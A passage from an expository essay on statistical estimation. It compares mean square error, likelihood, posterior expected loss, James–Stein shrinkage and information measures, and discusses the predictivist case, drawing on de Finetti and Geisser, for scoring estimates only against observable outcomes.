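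These criteria also ignore results that did not happen. In another of Cox's examples, the observed result is a 2, and two hypotheses each give it a probability of 0.05. The only difference that matters for a standard significance test is that the first hypothesis rules out 3 and 4, while the second gives them a combined probability of 0.05. The test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as high as the observed one, so it gives 0.05 for the first hypothesis and 0.10 for the second. The observation therefore appears to agree better with the second hypothesis. Cox finds it hard to see why it should, since both hypotheses make a 2 equally probable.

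The plan behind an experiment also affects bias but not likelihood ratios. Suppose one laboratory plans to run ten trials and another plans to stop at its third failure, and both end up with seven successes and three failures. The likelihood ratio between any two values of *p*, the probability of success, is the same for both laboratories. But the unbiased estimate of *p* is 7/10 for the first and 7/9 for the second.

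Cox doesn't treat likelihood as a complete answer. It is unclear how to handle other unknown quantities in the model, whether likelihood ratios from different problems are comparable, and what a given ratio means in practice. Likelihood also doesn't reflect the consequences of a wrong estimate, so it can't be used to decide how far to move an estimate away from 0 when reporting 0 for a small positive rate would be a serious mistake.

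### Posterior expected loss

*Posterior expected loss* accounts for how serious errors are, which fit and likelihood do not. The posterior is the distribution of the true value given the data and a prior. The posterior expected loss of an estimate is its average loss over the possible true values, weighted by the posterior. The observed data stay fixed while the unknown quantity varies.

With a uniform prior, the posterior after ten failures has density 11(1 − *p*)¹⁰, mean 1/12 and variance 0.0059. The posterior expected squared loss of an estimate *a* is

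0.0059 + (*a* − 1/12)²

The expected squared error is 0.0059 for *a* = 1/12 and 0.0128 for *a* = 0. So *a* = 0, which fits the data perfectly and has the highest likelihood, has more than twice the expected squared error, because *p* could be well above 0 but cannot be below it.

Squared loss gives the posterior mean, absolute loss gives the median, and a loss that penalizes all but very small errors equally gives the mode. After ten failures, these estimates are 0.083, 0.061 and 0. The estimate 0 is therefore defensible under posterior expected loss too, but only for someone who wants to be almost exactly right and does not mind how large the error is otherwise.

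### Averaging over data and averaging over true values

For any fixed prior, an estimator that minimizes posterior expected squared loss for each data set also minimizes the mean square error averaged over that prior. This holds even though posterior expected loss is an average over possible true values given the data, while mean square error is an average over possible data sets given the true value.

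To prove this, suppose for simplicity that θ can take a limited number of values. Let π(θ) be the prior probability of each value, and *f*(*x*|θ) the probability of data *x* if θ is the true value. The average risk of an estimator δ is

Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_x *f*(*x*|θ) *L*(θ, δ(*x*))

The product π(θ)*f*(*x*|θ) is the probability that θ is the true value and the data are *x*. It also equals *m*(*x*)π(θ|*x*), where *m*(*x*) is the overall probability of the data and π(θ|*x*) is the posterior. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

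Σ_x *m*(*x*) [Σ_θ π(θ|*x*) *L*(θ, δ(*x*))]

The expression in brackets is the posterior expected loss of the estimate δ(*x*). Each data set has its own bracket and its own estimate, so the choice for one data set does not restrict the choice for any other. Because the weights *m*(*x*) are never negative, minimizing every bracket minimizes the whole sum. The same argument holds for a continuous prior, with integrals in place of sums, and for losses other than squared error.

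In the ten trials with a uniform prior, all eleven counts have the same overall probability, so the average risk is the plain average of the eleven posterior expected losses:

| Successes | Posterior expected squared loss of *x*/10 | Posterior expected squared loss of (*x* + 1)/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0128 | 0.0059 |
| 2 | 0.0169 | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 0.0192 | 0.0192 |
| 7 | 0.0182 | 0.0171 |
| Average over all eleven counts | 0.0167 | 0.0139 |

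The averages are the same as those found earlier by averaging each rule's mean square error over *p*.

Two people who share a prior and a loss function will choose the same estimate, even if one averages over hypothetical data and the other uses only the observed data. They may still disagree about how much error to report with it. After ten failures, 0.0139 measures the error of the rule (*x* + 1)/12 in general, while 0.0059 measures the remaining uncertainty about *p* in this case. Similarly, in Cox's example, both sides would normally use the reading itself as the estimate and disagree only over whether its error variance is 50.5.

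They may also disagree about the prior. If *p* is the failure rate of a well-tested machine, and every value from 0 to 0.1 is equally plausible beforehand, then ten trials without a failure give a posterior mean of 0.041. The estimates 0 and 1/12 now have almost equal posterior expected losses of 0.0025, about three times that of the estimate 0.041. A criterion that uses only the observed data therefore still needs assumptions from outside the data.

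When two people report different estimates, it may even be impossible to tell whether they disagree about the prior or the loss. Spanos (2016), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, notes that giving certain true values more weight in the loss has the same effect as giving them more weight in the prior. For example, suppose two people both use the uniform prior and observe ten failures. One uses the loss (*a* − *p*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)], under which Hoff showed that *x*/10 is minimax. This penalty grows so fast as *p* approaches 0 that any estimate above 0 has an infinite expected loss, so that person reports 0. The other uses squared error and reports 0.083.

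One could avoid choosing a loss function by reporting the whole posterior. Anthony O'Hagan, whom Spanos quotes, argues that this is the only proper answer to the question of what one knows after seeing the data. Cox similarly distinguishes inferences, which measure uncertainty, from decisions, which also depend on losses. He counts an estimate with a standard error as an inference, and a single number on its own as a decision. Someone who has to enter one number in a budget or a risk calculation still has to make that decision.

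### Does only the actual true value matter?

Spanos objects to mean square error for a different reason. Statisticians usually treat it as a function over all possible values of θ, but the data came from only one, which he writes as θ*. He argues that the purpose of an estimator is to locate θ*, and that its performance at other values is irrelevant.

Spanos's main example is a "crystal ball" estimator that estimates the mean of a normal distribution as 7,405,926, whatever the data are. It is admissible, like the rule that always gives 0.3. He concludes that admissibility is useless even as a minimum requirement, and few defenders of mean square error would disagree.

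But his argument does not remove the need to consider other values. The mean square error of *x*/10 is lower than that of (*x* + 1)/12 if the actual success rate is 0.01 and higher if it is 0.5, so someone who does not know the rate has to consider both possibilities. Spanos replies that some properties hold at θ* without anyone knowing what θ* is. An unbiased estimator is right on average at θ*, and a 95 per cent confidence interval covers θ* 95 per cent of the time. That is true, but users can rely on these properties only because they hold for every value θ* might have. They also hold only if the model is right, and Gelman argues that unbiased estimates do not exist in realistic settings, with nonrandom samples and measurement error.

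The objection is weakest against the James–Stein estimator, Spanos's main target. That estimator has a lower total mean square error than the unadjusted measurements for every possible set of true means, including the actual one.

Spanos's argument is stronger when he asks why the total error should matter. As TU Berlin's *James–Stein Estimation* explains, the estimator does not improve every individual estimate. This is the same problem as with Clemente's salary, and it would remain even if everyone calculated mean square error only at θ*.

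Spanos instead proposes consistency as the minimum requirement, meaning that the estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate. This excludes the crystal ball. He also objects that neither the James–Stein estimator nor the unadjusted measurements can be consistent with only one measurement of each mean. But with *n* measurements of each mean, one can apply the James–Stein formula to the averages, allowing for their smaller variance. Both methods are then consistent, and the James–Stein estimator still has the lower total error at every *n*.

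Consistency also does not constrain estimates from small samples. The rules *x*/*n* and (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) both converge on *p*, so consistency is no reason to prefer either after ten trials. A rule that gives 0.3 for fewer than a million trials and the observed proportion from then on is also consistent.

### Fourteen means and a failed test

Vos (2026) argues in *Rethinking Mean Square Error* that an estimator can have a low mean square error and still be a poor basis for conclusions. The August 2025 version includes a simulation with fourteen means, in which the James–Stein estimates had a lower total error than the unadjusted measurements. Vos then used both to test hypotheses about the means.

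A useful test rejects a hypothesis more often when it is false than when it is true. In Vos's example, the James–Stein test did the reverse. It rejected a false hypothesis 3.8 per cent of the time when set to reject a true one 5 per cent of the time, and 0.9 per cent of the time when set to 1 per cent.

The James–Stein estimates and the unadjusted measurements also gave sharply conflicting p-values in 24 of 100 simulated samples. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the hypothesis as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. In one sample, the p-values were 0.0003 and 0.87, so one method gave strong evidence against the hypothesis and the other gave none.

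In that sample the James–Stein formula had reversed the sign of every measurement. With fourteen means, the multiplier is 1 − 12/*S*, which is negative when *S*, the sum of the squared measurements, is less than 12. This happens in about 39 per cent of samples if all the true means are zero, and rarely if they are far from zero.

The reversals also mean that different samples can give identical estimates. Suppose the squared measurements add up to 16. The multiplier is then 1/4, so measurements at a distance of 4 from zero become estimates at a distance of 1 in the same direction. A sample at a distance of 3 in the opposite direction has squares that add up to 9 and a multiplier of −1/3, so it gives the same estimates. In the July 2026 version, Vos shows that the formula pairs up samples in this way throughout, so someone who sees only the estimates cannot tell which sample of the pair occurred.

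The *positive-part* James–Stein estimator prevents the sign reversals by replacing a negative multiplier with zero. This lowers the total mean square error further. But it discards information, since every sample with a sum of squares below 12 gives an estimate of zero for all fourteen means.

Vos's results are a good reason not to use James–Stein estimates in a test designed for the original measurements, but they do not show that these are bad point estimates. James and Stein built their formula to reduce the total squared error of a set of point estimates, and someone who uses it for this can still run tests on the unadjusted measurements.

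Shrinkage can also improve confidence regions. *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures* (2012) describes regions for three or more means that are the same size as the usual ones but are centred on the positive-part estimate. These regions contain the true means more often, though the advantage disappears as the means move far from zero. Statisticians can give up the extra coverage to make the regions smaller. *Optimized recentered confidence spheres for the multivariate normal mean* (2014) recounts numerical results from 1983 and 2005 in which smaller regions kept the required coverage, provided there were enough means. However, *Improved estimation of the MSEs and the MSE matrices for shrinkage estimators* (2007) reports simulations in which coverage for some regions of this kind fell below the intended 95 per cent as the means moved away from zero.

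In *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, Efron (2023) defends shrinkage as a deliberate bias that improves the performance of a group of estimates. He describes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy controls. Each gene has a score with variance 1, centred on zero if the gene's activity does not differ between the groups. When the genes were tested one at a time, 401 had unusually high scores at the 5 per cent level, but about 302 would be expected to have such scores even if no gene differed.

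Efron tests the genes with the Benjamini–Hochberg rule (1995), which limits the expected proportion of false discoveries, rather than with their James–Stein estimates. A score of 3 has a p-value of 0.001 on its own, but in this study a gene with that score still has about a one in six chance of not differing. Efron regards this as shrinkage applied to significance levels. The James–Stein formula also has a limitation on these data. It reduces a score of 4 to 0.90, while a more flexible method that allows for a few large differences among thousands of negligible ones reduces it only to 2.56.

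### Information instead of error

Replacing squared error with another loss would not answer Vos's criticism. Vos objects that total squared error can depend on units, because it may add squared metres to squared counts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data could distinguish two distributions, has no units. But for these normal means it equals half the squared distance between the estimates and the true means, so Vos acknowledges that the James–Stein estimator performs better by this measure too.

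Vos therefore changes what counts as an estimate. A *generalized estimator* does not choose one value of the parameter. It gives each possible value a number that measures how far the data are from what one would expect if that value were true. For the ten trials, one can use the difference between the observed and expected counts, in standard deviations. After ten failures this is

−√[10*p*/(1 − *p*)]

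The curve is −1.05 at *p* = 0.1 and −2.07 at *p* = 0.3, so 0.3 fits the data much less well. Using the curve does not require concluding that success is impossible or choosing a prior.

To compare such estimators, Vos uses a quantity called Λ-information. One way to apply it to an ordinary estimator δ is

Λ = (rate of change of E_θ[δ] as θ changes)² / Var_θ(δ)

An estimator's information, Λ, is high if its average responds strongly to changes in the true value relative to its random variation. *Generalized Estimators, Slope, Efficiency, and Fisher Information Bounds* (2022) proves that Λ can never exceed the Fisher information, a property of the model that also determines the Cramér–Rao bound, whether or not the estimator is biased. The score, which is the derivative of the log-likelihood, reaches this limit at every true value, whereas no estimator has the lowest mean square error everywhere.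 The average of an unbiased estimator changes at the same rate as the true value, so comparing unbiased estimators by information agrees with comparing them by variance.

Mean square error and information differ when estimators are biased. *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* (Vos, 2026) examines Hodges's estimator, which is the sample mean unless that mean is close to zero, in which case it is half the sample mean. With 100 observations of variance 1, "close" means within about 0.32. If the true mean is zero, halving reduces the mean square error to about a quarter of the sample mean's. It does not improve the information, which is 98 per cent of the maximum, because the estimator also responds half as strongly to changes in the true mean. At true means around 0.19, where the estimator often switches between its two formulas, its information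 falls to 78 per cent of the maximum. Its mean square error is also worse in this region, reaching about 2.5 times the sample mean's.

For the ten trials, information cannot settle the original question. As *p* changes, the average of *x*/10 changes at a rate of 1, and the variance of *x*/10 is *p*(1 − *p*)/10. The average of (*x* + 1)/12 changes at a rate of 10/12, and its variance is 10*p*(1 − *p*)/144. Both rules have information 10/[*p*(1 − *p*)], the maximum. A rule that puts 80 per cent of its weight on a fixed guess and 20 per cent on *x*/10 also reaches the maximum, however bad the guess. Anyone who knows the rule can recover *x* from its estimate, so no information is lost. But a person who needs a number close to *p* would not consider the three rules equally good.

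Fisher information also depends on more than the data in hand, because the rate of change and the variance are both averages over all the samples that could arise from a given true value. For Cox's two instruments, the Fisher information is 1 with the precise instrument and 0.01 with the imprecise one. For the whole procedure, including the coin toss that chooses the instrument, it is 0.505, which is not the correct value for either instrument.

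## The argument for scoring only observable quantities

Mean square error depends on a supposed value of *p*, and posterior expected loss depends on a prior over such values. Statisticians who call themselves predictivists propose to leave *p* out of the scoring. Someone who estimates *p* as 0.7 can use that number to predict trial 11, then score the prediction against whether the trial succeeds or fails.

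### From de Finetti to Geisser

*De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) describes how the Italian statistician Corrado Gini calculated the probability of a given number of future successes after a given number of past ones in 1911, before the school existed. Gini thought probabilities were real frequencies, so one can make such predictions without doubting that *p* exists.

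Bruno de Finetti declared in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", a thesis that gives the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)* its title. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he rejected the idea that a person's probabilities are guesses about objective ones, and he assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify. On this view, a probability of 0.7 for heads on the next toss expresses how strongly a person expects heads, not a guess about a hidden property of the coin. Berkovitz argues that this did not make every opinion equally good, since de Finetti expected people to reason rigorously from all the information they had.

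De Finetti also discusses the purpose of forecasts in *Bayesian Statistical Inference* (1977), using the example of a restaurant keeper ordering supplies for the next day. Information about how many guests will come and what they will eat is worth whatever it can be expected to save by reducing errors in the order.

Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, criticized statisticians for taking a client's vague question, restating it as a question about a parameter, and then giving precise answers about something that often does not exist. This is comfortable for the statistician because no observation can show the answer was wrong. Someone who predicts observable quantities takes more of a risk, since a "sly client" can hold back some of the data and check the predictions against it.

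Geisser developed the approach further in a 1993 book, *Predictive Inference*. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser*, Christensen and Johnson (2007) summarize his position as the view that a model's success should be judged by the quality of its predictions. Billheimer defends the same view in *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility* (2019) and counts Aitchison and Dunsmore, who published a book on prediction in 1975, among its earlier advocates.

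Their case amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. To score an estimate, one needs something to compare it with.
2. Parameters are often just devices in a model, with nothing in the world that corresponds to them.
3. Whatever matters about a parameter makes a difference to things people can observe.

The conclusion is that people should score estimates only by the predictions they lead to.

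### What counts as something to compare with

The first premise is true of a single estimate, but statisticians can compare estimators without knowing the true value, as James and Stein did in their proof. Geisser could reply that such a proof assumes the model is correct and would be the same if the model were wrong, whereas a wrong model often produces visibly bad predictions.

The premise also needs a clear boundary between what people can and cannot observe. Geisser draws it broadly. He counts the speed of light as potentially observable because people can measure it, although with some error, and the total of a finite population because one could in principle record every member. The event can also be in the past. De Finetti writes, in a passage of the 1974 preface quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, that uncertainty about an unnoticed past is no different from uncertainty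 about the future.

A 2024 discussion on Andrew Gelman's blog shows how hard it is to separate observable quantities from unobservable ones. It began when Leo asked, in *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction*, whether statistical inference has any aim that cannot be described as prediction. One commenter replied that determining the mass of Saturn can be described as predicting what we will find its mass to be when we know it more precisely. If that counts as a prediction, so does every estimate, and the advice to score only predictions rules nothing out. Another commenter pointed out that most measurements depend on theories whose assumptions nobody can check by observation alone.

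### Constants and conveniences

Billheimer traces the habit of estimating parameters to the study of measurement error. A physicist who measures Planck's constant several times can treat each reading as the true constant plus an error, so it makes sense to ask how far the estimate is from the constant. But statisticians now use similar equations for mice, patients and schools, where the parameters describe hypothetical distributions chosen largely for convenience. Billheimer sees little reason to think these parameters exist outside our imagination.

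Physical constants remain a serious counterexample. Several people in the blog discussion mentioned *g*, the local acceleration due to gravity. In a vacuum, a ball takes √(2/*g*) seconds to fall one metre, and a one-metre pendulum takes 2π/√*g* seconds to complete a full swing. If *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, these times are 0.45 and 2.01 seconds. Someone who only wants to predict more one-metre drops can average earlier drop times without using *g*. But that average alone doesn't predict the pendulum's time, while a good estimate of *g* predicts both times and can be used in experiments nobody has thought of yet.

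Gelman made the related point in the discussion that even someone who cares only about prediction can be interested in parameters, because they can carry over to new settings in a way that a purely descriptive forecast cannot. A predictivist can answer that the new settings also produce observations, so one can score the estimate on those. That is fair, but people usually have to choose an estimate before they know which settings will matter. It is then useful to aim for a small error in *g*, because that helps in all of them.

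Geisser allows for such cases. He would restrict inference to potentially observable quantities "unless compelling reasons to contrary exist", and he counts measurable physical constants as observable. His criticism is much stronger against a parameter that appears in only one model of one data set.

### What exchangeability implies about *p*

The success rate *p* is harder to classify because it seems more real than a coefficient in an arbitrary equation but is not a constant of nature. A theorem by de Finetti helps clarify its status.

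A sequence of trials is *exchangeable* for someone who thinks that the order of the results carries no information. Such a person gives "success, success, failure" the same probability as "failure, success, success", and does the same for any reordering of a longer sequence. They can still learn about the next trial from earlier ones, so the trials need not be independent in their mind. After nine successes in ten trials, for example, they may well expect another success.

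De Finetti's *representation theorem*, usually cited from *La prévision* (1937), applies when a person holds this view of a sequence that could continue forever. The person must then believe, with probability one, that the proportion of successes will settle down to some limit. Call the limit *p* and the person's distribution for it π. Their probability for any particular sequence with *x* successes in *n* trials must be

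∫ *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ π(*p*) d*p*

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes this as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. The person's beliefs are the same as if someone had drawn a success rate from π and then tossed a coin with that rate. The unknown parameter is the long-run frequency, and the prior is an opinion about where that frequency will end up.

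With a uniform π, any sequence of seven successes and three failures has probability 1/1320. The same sequence followed by another success has probability 1/1980. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.667, the probability that trial 11 succeeds. This is also (*x* + 1)/12, the posterior mean of *p*, so someone who only wants to predict trial 11 and someone who estimates *p* under squared loss get the same number.

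The theorem therefore gives *p* a meaning that a predictivist can accept. A person who considers only observable trials, and thinks their order is irrelevant, has to reason as if there were an unknown success rate, which is the limit of the observed proportion of successes as the number of trials grows.

But the theorem does not show that the coin has a physical property *p*. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with draws from an urn of coloured balls. The urn has a fixed composition that the person doesn't know, and nobody drew that composition from a prior. The mixture describes how the person uses information, not how the urn was filled. They also warn that the usual shorthand of calling the observations independent given an unknown distribution can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists.

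The assumption of an endless sequence matters too. Suppose a bag contains one white ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. White first and black first are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coin tosses fits them. Because two whites are impossible, the probability of white, *p*, would have to be 0, but because two blacks are also impossible, it would have to be 1.

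The theorem also does not show that the order really is irrelevant. Fortini and Petrone cite a proof that if someone treats a sequence as exchangeable, their predictions converge to the long-run frequency with probability one, but that probability is calculated from the person's own beliefs. If a machine is wearing out and the person still treats its trials as exchangeable, their predictions can lag behind its falling success rate for as long as it runs.

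One can also start with a rule for predictions and find the prior it implies. For repeated trials, a rule implies a prior only if it ignores the order of past results and gives "success then failure" the same probability as "failure then success" for the next two trials. The rule (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) meets both conditions and implies the uniform prior. The rule *x*/*n* also meets them if one gives the first trial a one-half probability of success, but it implies an absurd prior, with half its weight on *p* = 0 and half on *p* = 1, under which a single success makes success certain in every later trial. Someone who adopts *x*/*n* only after seeing seven successes and three failures avoids this problem. Hoff's minimax rule fails the second condition because the number of successes and failures it adds to the data grows with *n*. After seven successes in ten trials, it gives success then failure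 a probability of 0.212 and failure then success 0.210.

### Scoring predictions trial by trial

To apply the predictivists' method to the ten trials, suppose there were seven successes and the trials continue. Before each new trial, both rules give a prediction from all the results so far. After the trial, each receives the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For five invented outcomes, the totals would be:

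| Trial | Outcome | Prediction of *x*/*n* | Prediction of (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) | Total score of *x*/*n* | Total score of (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | success | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.090 | 0.111 |
| 12 | failure | 0.727 | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.590 |
| 13 | success | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.730 | 0.718 |
| 14 | success | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| 15 | failure | 0.714 | 0.688 | 1.335 | 1.302 |

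Lower totals are better, and the lead changes three times in five trials. Philip Dawid, whom Fortini and Petrone place in the predictive tradition, made this kind of scoring the basis of an approach he called *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". It scores a forecaster only on the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. Unlike mean square error, the score does not depend on what the forecaster would have said about data that never occurred.

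In practice, individual outcomes are so noisy that it is hard to tell which estimate is better. Suppose *p* is really 0.6 and someone compares the fixed estimates 0.700 and 0.667 over new trials. The second has an expected advantage of 0.0056 per trial, but the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.033. The expected total advantage takes about 140 trials to reach twice its standard deviation. Those trials provide far more information about *p* than the original ten did, so nobody would still use either estimate.

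Updating the predictions does not help, because the two rules become more alike as the data accumulate. If *p* is 0.5, the total expected gain from using (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) from the eleventh trial onwards is only about 0.09, however long the record becomes, which is less than the 0.25 scored by a single prediction of one half.

Predictive scoring also requires choosing a loss function. Suppose the first ten trials all fail and the eleventh succeeds. Under squared loss, *x*/*n* scores 1 and (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) scores 0.84. Another common score is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under this score, (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) scores 2.48, while *x*/*n* receives an infinite penalty because it assigned the success zero probability. How much worse one prediction was than the other therefore depends on the score, even though the outcome is observed.

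Those who cannot wait for more trials can use *cross-validation*, which Geisser and Mervyn Stone invented independently. They leave out each observation in turn and predict it from the rest. With seven successes in ten, the squared errors total 2.59 for the plain proportion and 2.51 for the rule that adds one success and one failure. Always predicting one half does slightly better, at 2.50, so ten trials are evidently too few to show that either rule improves much on a fixed guess.

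Geisser's own method, *predictive sample reuse*, uses the omitted observations both to construct a prediction and to judge it. It combines a prior guess with the observed average, using the weight that would have best predicted the omitted observations. If the guess is one half, seven successes in ten trials give the observed proportion a weight of 0.39, so the prediction for trial 11 is 0.578. With six successes, the weight is zero and the prediction stays at one half. Geisser stresses that the weight is only a convenient way to form a prediction, not an estimate of some true value. Because choosing the weight already uses the omitted observations, he recommends a second round of omissions to compare the method fairly with others.

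### What observations may leave out

There are good reasons to think that everything important about a parameter shows up in observations. Billheimer imagines an experiment with ten treated and ten untreated mice, whose average responses are 18.3 and 14. The conventional test gives a p-value of 0.05, and the probability that the treatment lowers the average response in the whole population is about 0.025. But if someone repeats the experiment with ten new mice in each group, the probability that the treated group has the lower average is 0.08. With one mouse in each group, the probability that the treated mouse has the lower response is 0.27.

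All three probabilities are correct answers to different questions. If a scientist reports only the first, colleagues may be puzzled when they repeat the experiment and get a disappointing result. But as the future groups get larger, the prediction turns into the usual statement about the parameter, so someone who will treat a million animals has good reason to care about the population average.

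Uncertainty about a parameter also affects predictions of observable quantities, although a prediction about one trial may not show it. Suppose one person is certain that *p* is two thirds, while another started with a uniform prior and saw seven successes in ten trials. Both give success on trial 11 a probability of 0.667. For successes on both trials 11 and 12, the first person gives a probability of 0.444 and the second gives 0.462, because the second would learn from trial 11. A predictive score can distinguish them only if it covers several trials at once. It cannot distinguish models that have different parameters but make the same predictions about all observable quantities.

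Explanation is a harder case for the predictivist. A commenter on Leo's post gave the example of working out a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun. This can predict the height very well, but the shadow doesn't explain why the builders made the pole that tall. Another commenter, who was otherwise sympathetic to Leo, could not see how to treat attribution as prediction. To decide who pays, a court may need to know whether a chemical caused one worker's illness, but no later observation will reveal whether that worker would have stayed healthy without the chemical.

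The argument therefore gives anyone who wants to estimate a parameter some reason to name either an observation the parameter would help predict or a different purpose, such as explanation or legal responsibility. It does not show that only predictions should ever count.

### Truth and predictive accuracy

Philosophers have had a parallel debate about *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are instruments for making predictions. De Finetti held a strong version of this view. In his 1931 essay *Probabilism*, he wrote that natural laws keep all their value for forecasting even though it is meaningless to call them true.

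Sober (1999), in *Instrumentalism Revisited*, rejects this claim about meaning but sees some truth in the methodological claim that only predictive accuracy ultimately matters when scientists evaluate theories. To test the methodological claim, he looks for a case where scientists prefer a false hypothesis because it predicts better.

His example tests the hypothesis that two populations of corn plants have exactly the same average height against the hypothesis that their averages differ. Everyone knows in advance that the first is false, since two real populations will not match to a thousand decimal places. Yet if samples from the two average 60 and 62 inches, scientists will often decline to reject equality, and may predict new samples better by using 61 inches for both populations.

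The reason is the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose each sample has *n* plants and the heights have standard deviation σ. Using one shared average halves the variance of each estimate, from σ²/*n* to σ²/(2*n*), but adds a bias of half the true difference *d*. Under squared loss, the shared average is better if

*d* < √2 σ/√*n*

Sober reports a similar limit of 1.35σ/√*n* from a calculation by Branden Fitelson. With a standard deviation of 5 inches and ten plants per sample, assuming equality gives better predictions whenever the true difference is less than about 2.2 inches. With a thousand plants per sample, the limit falls to 0.22 inches.

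Scientists don't know the true difference, but Akaike's criterion estimates which hypothesis will predict better. It takes the logarithm of the highest likelihood each hypothesis can achieve and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. With ten plants per sample, allowing different averages raises the log-likelihood by only 0.4, less than the one subtracted for the extra parameter. With a thousand plants per sample and the same 2-inch difference, the increase is 40, which is enough to justify the extra parameter.

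Sober compares this to visiting a friend by bus. One of ten low-numbered buses stops at the friend's door, but nobody knows which, and the other nine go far away. All the high-numbered buses stop nearby. Someone who wants to get close should take a high-numbered bus, although it certainly won't reach the door.

A realist, who thinks science aims at truth, can reply that 61 and 61 are probably closer to the true averages than 60 and 62. Sober accepts this, but answers that scientists are still declining to reject a hypothesis they know is false. This is a good objection to the view that science only sorts hypotheses into true and false, but a much weaker one to scoring estimates by their distance from the truth, because the shared average also has a lower mean square error when the true difference is small.

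Sober suggests that truth and predictive accuracy may be separate goals, neither just a means to the other, and does not conclude that instrumentalism is correct. Scientists can believe, with good reason, both that the two averages differ and that the equal-averages model will predict better.

### Treating hidden quantities as missing data

In the blog discussion, Gelman proposed a position between the two sides, borrowed from the statistician Donald Rubin, who used to say that statistical inference is all about missing data. In a survey, the missing data are the answers of people outside the sample. In a causal study, they are the outcomes people would have had under the other treatment. In a forecast, they are future observations, and in Bayesian inference they include the unknown parameters.

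Rubin's description of unknown quantities as missing data avoids having to call them all predictions. One commenter mentioned models in which a system switches between hidden states and the researcher wants to know the probability of each state. No one will ever record these states, so it is more natural to call them missing than to speak of predicting them. Rubin's description does not explain how to score an estimate, though. Researchers can compare the estimate with the missing value if that value is later observed, but otherwise they still have nothing to score it against.

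Fortini and Petrone hold that Bayesian probability begins with observable events, and that parameters are tools for learning about them. But they also accept that a parameter may have a useful interpretation, and that inference about it is a central problem. They aim to recover such inferences from predictions, including those of algorithms whose designers never wrote down a prior. For example, someone who commits to giving the next trial a success probability of (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after any *x* successes in *n* trials has implicitly adopted a uniform prior on the long-run frequency of success. After seven successes in ten trials, that person is committed to a probability of 0.89 that this frequency is above one half.

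## When observed outcomes rank estimators as the true values would

Squared error favours the same estimate of *p*, on average, whether the estimates are compared with later trials or with *p* itself. If *p* is 0.6, the estimates 0.700 and 0.667 have squared losses of 0.0100 and 0.0044. Against a new trial, their expected losses are both 0.24 higher, at 0.2500 and 0.2444, so the gap between them stays the same.

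The extra 0.24 is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single trial. Something similar happens with any outcome *Y* whose expected value is the estimand θ. For a fixed estimate *a*, write

*Y* − *a* = (*Y* − θ) + (θ − *a*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over *Y* gives

E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = (θ − *a*)² + Var(*Y*) + 2(θ − *a*) E[*Y* − θ]

The last term is zero because *Y* equals θ on average. The variance of *Y* does not depend on *a*, so it cancels when we compare two candidates. With enough outcomes, we can therefore tell which estimate is closer to θ without observing θ.

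The score of a single estimate does not show its distance from θ, because the variance is usually unknown too. Two outcomes with the same θ and independent noise make it possible to estimate the squared distance without knowing the variance, because the product (*Y*₁ − *a*)(*Y*₂ − *a*) has expected value (θ − *a*)². For the estimate 0.7, the product is 0.09 after two successes, 0.49 after two failures and −0.21 after one of each. If *p* is 0.6, the product averages 0.01, the squared distance between 0.7 and 0.6.

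### What the identity requires

The outcome must be unbiased for the estimand. If it is too high by *b* on average, the scores favour the estimate closest to θ + *b*. Nagata and Oya (2012) doubt that a common proxy for daily volatility is unbiased, in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*.

The noise in the outcome must also be unrelated to the estimate. An estimate computed from data is itself random, and the identity then becomes

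E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = E[(*a* − θ)²] + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *a*)

The covariance is zero for a new, independent outcome, but not for one used to produce the estimate. When *p* is 0.5, the expected squared error on an eleventh trial is 0.2750 for *x*/10 and 0.2674 for (*x* + 1)/12, so the second rule is better. On the ten trials used to produce the estimates, the expected average squared errors are 0.2250 and 0.2257, so the order reverses. The rule *x*/10 fits the noise in those ten trials more closely, which lowers its error on them but not on new trials.

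### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error has no such identity. If an outcome is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the expected absolute error of an estimate *a* is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*a*

An estimate *a* of a probability *p* can be scored by its absolute difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When *p* is below one half, the expected error is smallest at *a* = 0. If *p* is 0.3, the estimate 0.3 has an expected error of 0.42 and the estimate 0 has 0.30, even though 0.3 is exactly right. Collecting more outcomes makes the average error more likely to favor the wrong estimate.

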